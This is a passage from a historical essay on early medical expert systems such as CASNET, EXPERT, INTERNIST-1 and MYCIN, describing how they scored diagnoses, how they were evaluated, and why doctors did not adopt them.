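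The alternatives came from a group of eye specialists called the Ophthalmological Network (ONET), which started in 1974. A demonstration of the prototype the year before had attracted researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and Johns Hopkins University, and others from the University of Illinois and the University of Miami joined later. From 1975 they could all use the program by connecting by telephone to time-shared computers at Stanford and Rutgers. Each specialist developed the model for one kind of glaucoma, entered difficult cases and reviewed the others' cases. The group compared opinions at regular meetings, and the computer scientists looked for similar cases that the program handled differently.

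The finished model had more than 100 states, 400 tests, 75 classification tables and 200 statements about diagnosis and treatment. The group wrote the consultation program in FORTRAN for speed and kept typing to a minimum because its users had little experience with computers. The program ran in 35K words of memory. ONET's records also served as a research database, in which doctors could look for signs that predicted how a patient would do. In principle the results could improve the model, as Warner hoped HELP's records would improve its rules.

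### EXPERT, a more general successor

The Rutgers group learned from the glaucoma work that strictly causal reasoning could produce correct conclusions but was too rigid. In much of medicine, doctors know which disease a pattern of findings usually indicates but not the mechanism behind it. The group completed CASNET in 1978 and developed a more general system, EXPERT, which let model builders decide how much to rely on causes and how much on practical rules.

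EXPERT had only two main kinds of element: findings and hypotheses. A hypothesis could be an internal state, a disease or a treatment, and the builder could arrange hypotheses both by cause and by category. Three types of rule connected the elements:

- Finding to finding: if the patient is male, mark all findings that occur only in women as false.
- Findings to hypothesis: if the patient has a rapid heartbeat and a fine tremor of the fingers, conclude hyperthyroidism, an overactive thyroid (0.5).
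- Hypothesis to hypothesis: if the patient has too little free thyroid hormone in the blood, conclude hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid (0.95).

When several rules supported one hypothesis, EXPERT used the largest weight instead of combining them. In a thyroid model that the group built with Robert Nordyke of the Straub Clinic in Hawaii, four rules for hyperthyroidism apply to a patient with a rapid heartbeat, a tremor, increased appetite and weight loss. The rules have weights of 0.5, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.6, so EXPERT gives hyperthyroidism a weight of 0.6. MYCIN's formula would have given 0.96, although the four rules largely repeat the same findings.

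Taking the largest weight prevented this double counting, but the builder had to write a separate rule for every combination that deserved a higher weight. The published part of the thyroid model has 14 rules for hyperthyroidism alone. Shortliffe had told MYCIN's rule writers to do something similar, which was inconvenient for them in the same way.

A sample session concerned an imaginary woman of 21 with two abnormal hormone tests. From the low free hormone, the program gave hypothyroidism a weight of 0.95. It gave the physical signs of the disease only 0.24, but this rose to 0.90 when the user entered a slow ankle reflex. A user could ask which rule had set a weight. The builder fixed the order of the rules in advance, so EXPERT did not use backward chaining, and the group believed that this made it much more efficient.

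The largest early application was in rheumatology, with Gordon Sharp's group at the University of Missouri. A model with eight hypotheses and about 100 rules agreed with the doctors in 131 of 139 complex cases (94 percent). It did worst on primary Raynaud's disease, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers, agreeing in 15 of 20 cases. The group had revised the model against clinical cases through six versions, so its accuracy with new patients elsewhere could well have been lower.

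### INTERNIST-1 and the failure of its first causal model

Jack Myers stepped down as chairman of medicine at Pittsburgh in 1970, after 15 years. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he explains that two problems led him to computers. Internal medicine had grown too large for any one person to know, and busy doctors often failed to think of the right diagnosis, especially if it was rare. He began working with Harry Pople, a computer scientist who knew no medicine. Myers took him step by step through dozens of clinicopathological cases (difficult published cases with a confirmed diagnosis) and explained what each finding suggested and why.

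Pople's first program used a network of causes, as CASNET did. Myers had brought in so much anatomy and physiology to explain his reasoning that the program was slow and often got stuck in loops. Miller (2010) adds in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that the program's running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. It searched for a single explanation of all the findings, so two unrelated diseases, or one irrelevant finding, could keep it from reaching an answer. CASNET had about 100 states for one organ, but the same approach was impractical for the whole of internal medicine, at least on the computers of the early 1970s.

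Myers and Pople then chose a simpler method. Randolph Miller, who joined as a medical student in 1973, wrote the program that Myers used to enter and edit the knowledge base.

### Three numbers for a finding

The new knowledge base consisted of disease profiles, each a list of the findings that occur in one disease. A student or doctor typically spent two to four weeks reading 50 to 250 articles to write a profile. Myers included a finding only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had seen themselves. By 1982, 15 person-years of work had produced more than 500 profiles and about 3,550 findings. Each profile listed about 85 findings on average.

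Each finding in a profile had two weights. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, was how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of this disease rather than others. The frequency, from 1 to 5, was how often patients with the disease have the finding. A third number, the import, belonged to the finding itself and showed how important it was to explain it. A massively enlarged spleen had an import of 5, and loss of appetite had 1. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, give the points for each:

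| Number | Finding present and on the profile (evoking strength) | Finding on the profile but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not on the profile (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a man with a long history of alcoholism has jaundice, an enlarged liver, spider-shaped blood vessels in his skin and a sharp chest pain when he breathes, but no fever. The program compares two types of liver inflammation, alcoholic hepatitis and viral hepatitis. The evoking strengths and frequencies for alcoholic hepatitis come from the published profile. The imports and all the figures for viral hepatitis are invented.

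| Finding | Alcoholic hepatitis | Viral hepatitis |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholism | +10 | −6 |
| Jaundice | +4 | +10 |
| Enlarged liver | +4 | +4 |
| Spider-shaped vessels | +10 | −6 |
| Chest pain | −10 | −10 |
| No fever | −15 | −7 |
| Total | 3 | −15 |

Alcoholic hepatitis leads by 18 points. INTERNIST-1 concluded a diagnosis, whatever its score, only when that diagnosis led its nearest competitor by at least 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points it gave for a finding that proves a disease by itself. If two to four diagnoses were within 45 points of the leader, the program asked questions that would spread their scores apart. If there were five or more, it tried to eliminate some. If the nearest competitor was 46 to 89 points behind, it looked for strong evidence in favor of the leader. It asked about the history and physical signs before asking for expensive or dangerous tests.

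Suppose a liver biopsy shows two changes, each with an evoking strength of 3 for alcoholic hepatitis. Together they add 40 points to its score. If neither change is on the profile for viral hepatitis and each has an import of 4, together they take 40 points from that disease's score. The gap between the scores is now 98 points, so the program concludes alcoholic hepatitis.

These scores were not probabilities. The frequency numbers came from published reports of patients, but the evoking strengths came mainly from the judgment of Myers and other senior doctors. In *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, Heckerman and Miller considered two probabilistic meanings for an evoking strength, one based on its definition and the other on how the scoring used it. The probabilistic meaning of MYCIN's certainty factors was similarly unclear.

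### Which diagnoses compete?

A patient's chest pain may have nothing to do with his liver. A program that compares every disease with every other would treat a clot in the lung as a rival to hepatitis, though he could easily have both. INTERNIST-1 avoided this by treating two diseases as competitors only if both together explained no more of the patient's findings than one of them did alone.

Alcoholic hepatitis leaves only the chest pain unexplained, while viral hepatitis also leaves the alcoholism and the spider-shaped vessels unexplained. Viral hepatitis explains nothing that alcoholic hepatitis doesn't, so the program treats the two as competing diagnoses. A clot in the lung explains the chest pain but, in this example, none of the other findings. The clot and alcoholic hepatitis each explain something the other doesn't, so the program treats the clot as a possible additional disease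 and sets it aside.

After concluding alcoholic hepatitis, the program removed the findings that this diagnosis explained and started again with the rest. It also gave a bonus to diseases linked to the diagnosis. Hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that results from liver failure, got an extra 40 points because alcoholic hepatitis can cause it. The program continued until only unimportant findings remained. Myers recalls that it once made eleven correct diagnoses in a single patient.

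Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, considered this grouping more important than the scores. He argued that most diagnostic programs required the doctor to know in advance which diseases to choose among, and that a doctor who knew this often did not need help. The difficult cases were those in which the doctor could not tell which findings belonged together. This is a fair criticism of the Leeds program, which had a list of seven causes of abdominal pain, although even with a short list a junior surgeon could still choose wrongly between appendicitis and non-specific pain.

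INTERNIST-1 dealt with one group of competing diagnoses at a time, so it couldn't consider all of a patient's problems together before reaching a diagnosis. It also couldn't withdraw a diagnosis if later evidence contradicted it. Pople himself maintained that the simplest explanation is a useful guide to where to look but not a valid basis for a final judgment, and that a program should be able to undo choices made on that basis.

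### The Present Illness Program

The Present Illness Program, which Gorry and Schwartz developed with Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer at MIT and Tufts, imitated a doctor taking the history of a patient's current illness. Kassirer and Gorry recorded experienced doctors questioning a simulated patient and found that they formed hypotheses after a few facts, then used those hypotheses to decide what to ask next. The program accepted a diagnosis if its score passed a fixed threshold, while INTERNIST-1 required a lead over competing diagnoses. Sherman (1981), in *A Comparative Study of Computer-Aided Clinical Diagnosis of Birth Defects*, tried both methods with the same knowledge base of birth defects. Pople reports that the INTERNIST-1 method reached the correct diagnosis in 34 of 35 cases and no diagnosis in the other. The Present Illness Program's method reached the correct diagnosis in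 30 cases, no diagnosis in four and an incorrect diagnosis in two, one of which is also counted among the 30 because the method gave both diagnoses. The differences were not statistically significant, but the individual cases support Pople's argument. Both incorrect diagnoses had a close competitor that would have stopped INTERNIST-1 from accepting them. In three cases, missing or irrelevant findings kept the correct diagnosis below the fixed threshold even though it was well ahead of the others.

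### What could each kind of knowledge explain?

MYCIN could show a doctor the rules and facts it had used to reach a conclusion, but often not the biology behind the rules. The advantage of rules was that they could record any regularity a specialist had noticed, even if nobody knew its cause.

INTERNIST-1's lists could show which findings fitted a disease, which expected findings were missing and which findings remained unexplained. Identifying unexplained findings is valuable when a patient has several diseases, and MYCIN's rules had no general way to do it. The lists were much less useful for explaining how a disease produced a finding, because they mixed the results of a disease with the conditions that lead to it. In one case the program found that a patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder, and treated her low blood potassium as explained because it was on the disease's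 list. But low potassium helps to bring on hepatic encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium.

CASNET could explain how one state led to another, what was likely to happen next, and why a treatment that lowered the pressure might save the patient's sight. But it still relied on specialists' rules to link findings to states, and it could explain why a particular reading counted as 0.7 for cupping no better than MYCIN could explain one of its certainty factors. Kulikowski and Weiss suspected that experts often justify a conclusion after reaching it by other means, so they aimed for a coherent set of conclusions rather than a step-by-step imitation of a specialist's reasoning.

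Internal states can also prevent some double counting. When one form of the pigment bilirubin builds up in the blood, it usually appears in the urine too, and INTERNIST-1 awarded points for both findings. Miller and colleagues wanted to place a state for abnormal bilirubin metabolism between these findings and the diseases, and give the weight to that state instead. They proposed a network of such states, which would have brought INTERNIST-1 closer to CASNET and to the causal model that Myers and Pople had abandoned ten years earlier.

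Pople began work on CADUCEUS, a successor to INTERNIST-1 with causal links. It required far more detailed descriptions of each disease, including its course and severity, which published articles seldom reported in a consistent form. According to Miller, Myers said he had already worked on the existing knowledge base for ten years and did not have another hundred left for the new one.

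## How good was the advice of MYCIN, CASNET and INTERNIST-1?

To test a program's advice, researchers need something to compare it with. INTERNIST-1's builders could use published cases in which a pathologist had confirmed the diagnosis. MYCIN's builders had a harder problem, because specialists disagree about which drugs to give before the laboratory has identified the organism. CASNET judged each patient's type of glaucoma, its severity, the current treatment and what to do next, so Kulikowski and Weiss thought that counting its answers as just right or wrong would oversimplify.

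### MYCIN's first two tests

By 1973 the MYCIN group had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through the program, revising the rules whenever they found a problem. Cohen and Axline were increasingly impressed by its advice, but the group did not want to rely on anecdotes. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, describes the three formal tests that followed.

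Shortliffe ran the first evaluation of MYCIN for his 1974 thesis. Five faculty members and fellows in Stanford's infectious disease division reviewed 15 cases. Each ran the first case through MYCIN himself, then read printouts of its questions and advice for the other 14. They judged whether the program was right about which patients needed treatment, which organisms mattered, what those organisms were and which drugs to give. They approved of just under 75 percent of its advice.

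A score of 75 percent seemed low for an expert program, but the group could not tell whether it was good because nobody knew what a human specialist would score with the same judges. The judges also knew that they were assessing a computer, and there were signs that they held it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague. They complained that they could not get a real sense of the patient from a printout. Because they worked at Stanford, where the rules came from, their approval was weak evidence that the advice would suit hospitals with different prescribing habits and resistant bacteria.

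For the second test, in the mid-1970s, the group recruited five judges from Stanford and five from elsewhere, paid them a small fee and gave them copies of 15 patients' charts instead of printouts. Some judges took more than a year to return the forms. Approval was again about 75 percent, although the group had considerably improved the rules since the first test. The group began to wonder whether specialists disagreed so much that no prescriber could score higher.

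### Ten prescribers and eight judges

The third test answered that question by assessing human prescribers in the same way. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the design, which covered meningitis whose cause the laboratory had not yet identified.

A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The ten had to include one to three viral cases, at least one tuberculous case, at least one fungal case, and bacterial cases with and without organisms visible under the microscope. For each patient, the researchers wrote a detailed summary of everything known before treatment began. They ran MYCIN on the summaries without changing the program.

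Eight people at Stanford with no connection to the project prescribed from the same summaries: five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. They could consult any books and had no time limit. MYCIN's prescriptions and the treatment that the county hospital had actually given brought the total to ten sets.

The judges were eight specialists from other institutions who had published on the treatment of meningitis. They received the ten prescriptions for each case in a standard format and in random order, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. Each judge first wrote down his own prescription, then rated each of the ten as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

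| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which at least five of the eight judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
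| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the most acceptable ratings, but it led the best faculty member by only two out of 80. The differences among the ten prescribers as a group were statistically significant, but the student's low score accounts for about half of the variation in their totals, so this doesn't show that MYCIN's lead was significant. The result does support the claim that MYCIN chose drugs about as well on these cases as Stanford's specialists, three of whom had published enough on meningitis to qualify as judges themselves.

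In the three cases in which MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone, and many of the judges wanted two drugs. One of these patients had meningococcal meningitis. Four judges also chose penicillin alone for this patient, while the four who rejected MYCIN's choice added chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism. A majority required five votes, so the even split counted against MYCIN.

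The last column of the table seems more objective, because the laboratory eventually identified the organisms, but it does not count unnecessary drugs as failures. Five of its seven failures concerned a patient with tuberculous meningitis, for whom the prescribers chose drugs that do not work against tuberculosis or no drugs at all. A doctor could avoid such failures by giving every patient several powerful antibiotics, and the county hospital's doctors came close to doing this. They missed no organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs bring side effects and can lead to new infections, so the researchers needed judges to decide whether each prescription balanced these risks against the risk of missing an organism.

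### How far did the judges agree?

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, reexamined the 800 ratings and found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 percent of the time. Two people who accepted prescriptions at random at the judges' overall rate of 53.5 percent (428 of 800) would have agreed nearly as often, about 50 percent of the time (0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50).

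Letsinger also looked at each of the 100 combinations of prescriber and case. In 53 of them, between three and five of the eight judges accepted the treatment, so there was no two-thirds majority either way. He checked whether the disagreement came from a few unusual cases, from some judges being stricter than others, or from rival schools of thought, but each of these explained little of it.

Some judges contradicted themselves. In 15 ratings, a judge rejected a treatment identical to his own choice, and in 22 others he rated the same treatment differently for two prescribers. This probably happened because the forms showed doses as well as drugs, and some judges seem to have marked prescriptions down for the dose, though the researchers had told them to rate only the choice of drug. These 37 ratings average nearly four per prescriber, which is more than MYCIN's lead over the best faculty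 member.

The 65 percent is an approval rate from judges who often disapproved of each other's prescriptions, so it does not mean that MYCIN was right about two patients in three. When Letsinger scored each judge's own prescriptions using the other judges' ratings, the average was about 70 percent. Half of the judges scored higher than every prescriber, including MYCIN. The judges may have had an unfair advantage, because they could look at the ten prescriptions on the next page before writing their own.

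MYCIN's builders concluded that its 75 percent rate in the earlier tests was better than Stanford's faculty could generally achieve. This comparison is weak because the earlier tests used different patients, a different infection and different forms. On the meningitis cases, where MYCIN and the faculty can be compared directly, MYCIN's rate was ten points lower than in the earlier tests.

Disagreement of this kind also makes it hard to detect real differences in skill. If the judges had decided at random, every prescriber would have scored about 40 out of 80, and a poor program would have looked as good as a specialist. The judges did better than that, since the student and the resident scored well below most of the specialists, as one would expect. But the test could not have shown a small difference between MYCIN and a good specialist, whichever was better.

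### CASNET before the eye doctors

The Rutgers group first tested CASNET on 40 difficult cases. CASNET misdiagnosed some, but diagnosed all 40 correctly after the group improved the model. This showed that the group could fix errors without causing new ones in the other cases, but it didn't show how well CASNET would diagnose new patients.

CASNET had a more public test at the 1976 glaucoma symposium. Douglas Anderson, who chaired the symposium, entered the cases in advance, and nobody altered the program's conclusions before a panel of specialists discussed the same patients. Kulikowski and Weiss report that CASNET's list of alternatives included the panel's main interpretation in almost all cases. They don't give the number of cases, and the standard was lenient, since a program that lists several alternatives has several chances to match.

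Anderson told the audience he had thought "for sure this is one case that the computer would miss", referring to the 87-year-old man with a closed angle in one eye. One panelist, Shaffer, had just suggested a ciliary block because the two eyes differed in depth. CASNET raised the same possibility, using a similar rule that its own specialists had supplied. The match is impressive, but the panel and the program were not independent. Shaffer had written a glaucoma textbook with Bernard Becker, one of the specialists who helped to develop CASNET, and the program printed a passage from that book to support its advice. Anderson joined CASNET's network of collaborators that year.

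At the eye doctors' convention that followed, the Rutgers group set up the program as an exhibit and encouraged visitors to try it on their own difficult cases. Forty-nine returned a questionnaire, though not all of them answered every question:

| Question | Highest rating | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How competent is the program? (44 answers) | Expert: 25% | Very competent: 52% | Acceptably competent: 18% | Inadequate: 5% |
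| How useful is it for glaucoma research? (41 answers) | 71% | 24% | 5% | 0% |
| How important is it for health care? (45 answers) | 45% | 42% | 11% | 2% |

The 5 percent who found CASNET inadequate were two doctors whose patients had other diseases that the model did not yet cover. Eye doctors are a demanding audience for such a program, and they could bring cases its builders had never seen. But those who stop at an exhibit and fill in a form are probably more interested in computers than their colleagues. Each doctor also judged the program on different patients, knew the advice came from a program, and could compare it only with their own opinion, because no human specialist answered the same questions.

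CASNET's collaborators estimated separately that it reached reasonable, and often sophisticated, judgments in about 75 percent of difficult cases. Kulikowski and Weiss thought this figure agreed well with the 77 percent of visitors who had called the program expert or very competent. But the first figure is a share of cases and the second is a share of doctors, and a doctor might call a program very competent whether it handled 60 percent of cases well or 95 percent. The collaborators had also supplied much of the knowledge they were judging.

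The most independent test of CASNET took place in Japan in 1978, with patients and a specialist from outside the group that had built the model. F. Mizoguchi of the Tokyo University of Science installed the program and ran it on 12 complex cases from the records of an eye specialist, Y. Kitazawa. In 11 of them, its conclusions agreed substantially with Kitazawa's. The exception involved Harada's disease, which Kulikowski and Weiss describe as a characteristically Japanese form of glaucoma. But 11 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of agreement anywhere from about 62 percent to more than 99 percent, and the program was compared with only one specialist. The test also revealed a different Japanese way of reasoning about glaucoma, which CASNET's developers began adding to the program.

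### INTERNIST-1 and the hospital's published cases

The Pittsburgh group tested INTERNIST-1 on the clinicopathological cases that Massachusetts General Hospital publishes in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Mass General's *History of the MGH Case Records* explains that these cases come from conferences where a guest doctor tries to diagnose a real patient from the history and early test results. A pathologist then presents the confirmed diagnosis. Each published case therefore includes both the correct diagnosis and a doctor's attempt to reach it.

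Miller and colleagues chose cases from 1969 because they had never run any from that year through the program. Of the first 42, they kept the 19 in which INTERNIST-1's knowledge base covered every major diagnosis. They entered only what the guest doctor had known, and left the knowledge base unchanged during the test. Miller later wrote that Myers had decided early on never to adjust the knowledge base to improve results on particular test cases. That policy makes this result more trustworthy than CASNET's 40 out of 40.

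The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses between them. The researchers counted a diagnosis as firm if the doctor or program stated it outright, and as tentative if it came first on a list of unresolved possibilities.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's doctors | Guest discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and firm | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong and firm | 5 | 8 | 11 |
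| Wrong and tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58 percent), the hospital's doctors 28 (65 percent) and the discussants 35 (81 percent). With only 19 patients, the gap of three between the program and the hospital's doctors is too small to mean much, but the discussants' lead of ten over the program is less likely to be due to chance. Roughly three-quarters of firm diagnoses were correct for the program and for both groups of doctors, but the program made fewer of them and missed more diseases.

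More facts alone would not have prevented several of INTERNIST-1's errors. In one case, the program could not tell whether pressure on the patient's stomach came from the direction of the pancreas or the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient who had pancreatitis. In two others, it failed to recognize how severe a problem was. Its most common error, made six times, was to attribute a finding to a disease it had already diagnosed when the finding had another cause. Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use, a more cautious conclusion than the builders of MYCIN or CASNET reached.

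The comparison favored the program in some ways. The knowledge base covered only about 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, and dropping 23 of the 42 cases removed every patient with a major disease it did not contain. Miller and colleagues defended this by arguing that the program could not diagnose such a disease. That is fair in a test of the program's reasoning, but a doctor with a puzzling patient cannot know in advance whether the knowledge base includes the disease. Project members had also read the final diagnoses before they translated the case histories into the program's fixed vocabulary, so they may have chosen terms that fit those diagnoses. The program also drew on medical articles published up to about 1981, while the doctors had only the medical knowledge of 1969.

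In other ways the comparison put the program at a disadvantage. The hospital's doctors had seen the patients, and the discussants were specialists who knew that a published case was likely to involve something unusual.

*Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994) reports an outside group's test of Quick Medical Reference, INTERNIST-1's successor, and three other programs. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases involving real patients. The programs' proportions of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 percent, and no program was best on every measure. The cases and programs differed from those of the 1982 test, but the range is close enough to INTERNIST-1's 58 percent to suggest that its builders had not greatly overstated its accuracy.

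### Builders as testers, and patients nobody followed

The people who built the programs ran all the tests from the 1970s and 1982 except the Japanese one. Victor Yu, the first author of the meningitis study, had written MYCIN's meningitis rules. Builders have an interest in a good result, and the MYCIN group did the best job of limiting its own influence. An outsider chose the cases, and outsiders judged the advice without knowing which of it came from the program. The INTERNIST-1 group took its cases and correct answers from a journal but prepared the input itself. At the CASNET exhibit, nothing prevented a doctor's enthusiasm or suspicion about computers from affecting his rating.

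All three groups preferred difficult cases, which was sensible for programs meant to act as specialists. Yu and colleagues argued that ten consecutive meningitis patients might have been too alike to make a good test. But percentages from difficult cases are a poor guide to how a program would do with ordinary patients. It might do better because their cases are easier, or it might suggest rare diseases to people who have common ones. Measuring how often that would happen required a series of unselected patients.

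The programs also relied on people to do part of the work first. MYCIN and the Stanford prescribers worked from summaries written after someone had examined the patient, ordered tests and recorded the results. Like Warner's heart program, MYCIN might have been less accurate with findings from an inexperienced doctor, though Yu and colleagues give one example of a finding it could have done without. A patient had purple skin spots that pointed to meningococcal meningitis, but even if the doctor had missed them, MYCIN would have recommended treatment for it because of the patient's age and spinal fluid tests.

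None of these tests measured whether patients did better. The meningitis study could not have, because the patients had already left the hospital or died, and nine of the ten prescriptions for each of them were never given. The Leeds group, by contrast, had counted burst appendixes and unnecessary operations. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps in developing an expert system. The fourth is a structured test of its advice, the fifth is a test of whether users accept it, and the seventh is studies of its effects in wide use. MYCIN was one of the few expert systems that had reached the fourth step, and almost none had been formally tested for user acceptance.

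A program can help patients without outperforming specialists. The resident and the student in the meningitis study, whose acceptance rates were 45 and 30 percent, had much more to gain from MYCIN's advice than the faculty did. Perhaps the county doctors who prescribed too many drugs did too. None of them saw the program's advice during the study, so the results could not establish whether they would have followed it.

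## Why did the programs stand alone, and why did doctors not adopt them?

MYCIN's builders never found out whether doctors would follow its advice. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of their 1984 book, they intended to test the program on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its knowledge base in 1978. Doctors did not exactly reject MYCIN, because nobody offered it to them for use with patients. Its builders expected doctors to reject it and moved on to other work. INTERNIST-1's builders judged their program too unreliable for clinical use.

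The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, almost certainly never cleared MYCIN or INTERNIST-1. *The Expansion of Artificial Intelligence in Modifying and Enhancing the Current Management*, a 2024 review by Khalid, Stoev and colleagues about bulges in the body's main artery, calls MYCIN and INTERNIST the foremost AI technologies "to gain clearance from the FDA". But MYCIN never reached a ward trial, and INTERNIST-1 ran on a research computer that only approved projects could use, so there was no product to clear. Miller covers INTERNIST-1's funding, testing and later commercial history in detail and mentions no clearance.

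### A terminal and a distant computer

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter by MYCIN's builders, explains that a Stanford doctor considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. The meningitis consultation described earlier had 43 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When many people were using MYCIN's computer, the program paused between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. The builders called this "clearly unacceptable".

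Retyping data wasted time and risked copying errors. It also meant that MYCIN had no data on a patient until someone consulted it. Unlike HELP, it could not detect when a new culture result showed that the previous day's prescription was wrong.

MYCIN's backward chaining also annoyed doctors, because they could not begin with the fact they thought most important and had to wait until the program asked for it. The builders had chosen backward chaining largely because it let doctors give short answers to specific questions, so the program did not have to interpret free English. Alain Bonnet, a visitor from France, tried to remove the restriction in the mid-1970s with BAOBAB, a program that accepted a description of the patient at the start, but it never worked well enough to go into MYCIN.

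MYCIN's builders considered linking its computer to the laboratory machines, but they had no resources for the job and doubted that a research computer could give doctors reliable service even with the link. Moving MYCIN to its own machine was also difficult, because the program needed a lot of computing power and rewriting it in another programming language would have taken a great deal of work by someone who knew it intimately. Colleagues had just rewritten part of DENDRAL this way, so the group knew how much work was involved. They thought it worthwhile only for a program that many people would use, and few were likely to use MYCIN in its existing form.

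INTERNIST-1 took even longer, typically 60 to 90 minutes per case by Miller's estimate. In that time, the doctor translated the patient's findings into the program's fixed vocabulary, entered them and watched the program work slowly towards a diagnosis. Myers seldom typed. He dictated his edits to the knowledge base to his assistant, Roseann Thomas, who typed them over a line that at first carried about ten characters a second.

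### SUMEX-AIM and the Rutgers workshops

MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 both ran on SUMEX-AIM, a shared computer at Stanford. According to a history by its director, Thomas Rindfleisch, SUMEX-AIM was meant to promote AI research in biology and medicine and to show that research groups across the country could share a computer over a network. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for it from 1973 to 1992. It began with a PDP-10, a large time-shared machine that distant users reached through early networks, including ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. This remote access was a real advantage for researchers. SUMEX's staff pointed out in a grant proposal that some of the most notable AI projects had needed only a terminal and a network connection, with no computer on site.

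Half of the machine's capacity went to Stanford's medical school and half to users elsewhere, who needed the approval of national committees. About 20 projects eventually used it. Besides the medical programs, they included PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient in an interview, and a program that helped chemists plan how to make new molecules. The history mentions demonstrations for selected physicians and medical students, but routine patient care was not one of the machine's purposes. A doctor who wanted help with a patient but had no research grant had no obvious way to get an account.

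Rutgers University's *Proceedings of the First Annual A.I.M. Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Workshop* (1975) describes a four-day meeting in June 1975 at which the builders of MYCIN, CASNET, INTERNIST-1 and the Present Illness Program presented their work on the same morning. Nobody prepared formal papers; the organizers preferred short talks, recorded discussions and long sessions in which participants could try the programs on computers at Rutgers and Stanford. This suited people who wanted to compare ways of representing knowledge, but the workshop was less suited to finding out what ordinary doctors wanted, because nearly all of the 28 listed panelists worked on the systems under discussion or on the computer that ran them.

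One of the exceptions, William Yamamoto of George Washington University, told the others that the phrase "artificial intelligence" would "arouse a basic hostility" in many physicians. He said doctors would gladly leave drips to the nurse and drugs to the pharmacologist, but kept for themselves the work they considered intelligent, which was the work the programs imitated.

Research funding favored new prototypes over finished products. MYCIN's builders struggled to get money to add medical knowledge once the program was large and competent. They also admit to losing interest. They preferred to work on the weaknesses they had found in MYCIN's design in a new system, and their two infection specialists, Axline and Yu, were leaving Stanford. Miller, at Pittsburgh, similarly says that further development of a mature program no longer counts as research, and that its builders have to find a hospital,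 a group of paying users or a company to support it. Researchers could get a grant and a doctorate for a new way of representing disease, but probably not for connecting a program to the laboratory's computer.

Both the builders and NIH expected the programs to move beyond the prototype stage soon. In *The Seeds of Artificial Intelligence*, a booklet for NIH, Freiherr (1980) called most such systems "still immature" but reported that some were already moving into real-world use and that others would follow within a few years. In its *Annual Report* (1981), SUMEX-AIM expected better microelectronics to make routine use more practical.

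### What 146 doctors wanted from a program

In August 1980 Stanford held a two-day course on medical AI for doctors, and the MYCIN group used it to study doctors' opinions. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (first published in 1981) reports on 146 physicians, 85 of whom had registered for the course. The other 61 were the 41 percent who responded from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors who were not attending.

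The questionnaire had three main parts. In the first, doctors judged whether eight uses of computers were acceptable, ranging from keeping medical records to substituting for doctors in places that lacked them. On average, doctors accepted 5.5 of the eight uses, while surgeons accepted only 4.35. Doctors were more willing to accept programs that helped them than programs that took over something they did themselves.

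The second part asked what consultation programs ought to be able to do. Ratings ran from -2 (unimportant) to +2 (important), and these are nine of the 15 statements:

| A consultation program should ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions on diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
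| make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| respond to the voice and not require typing | 0.26 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

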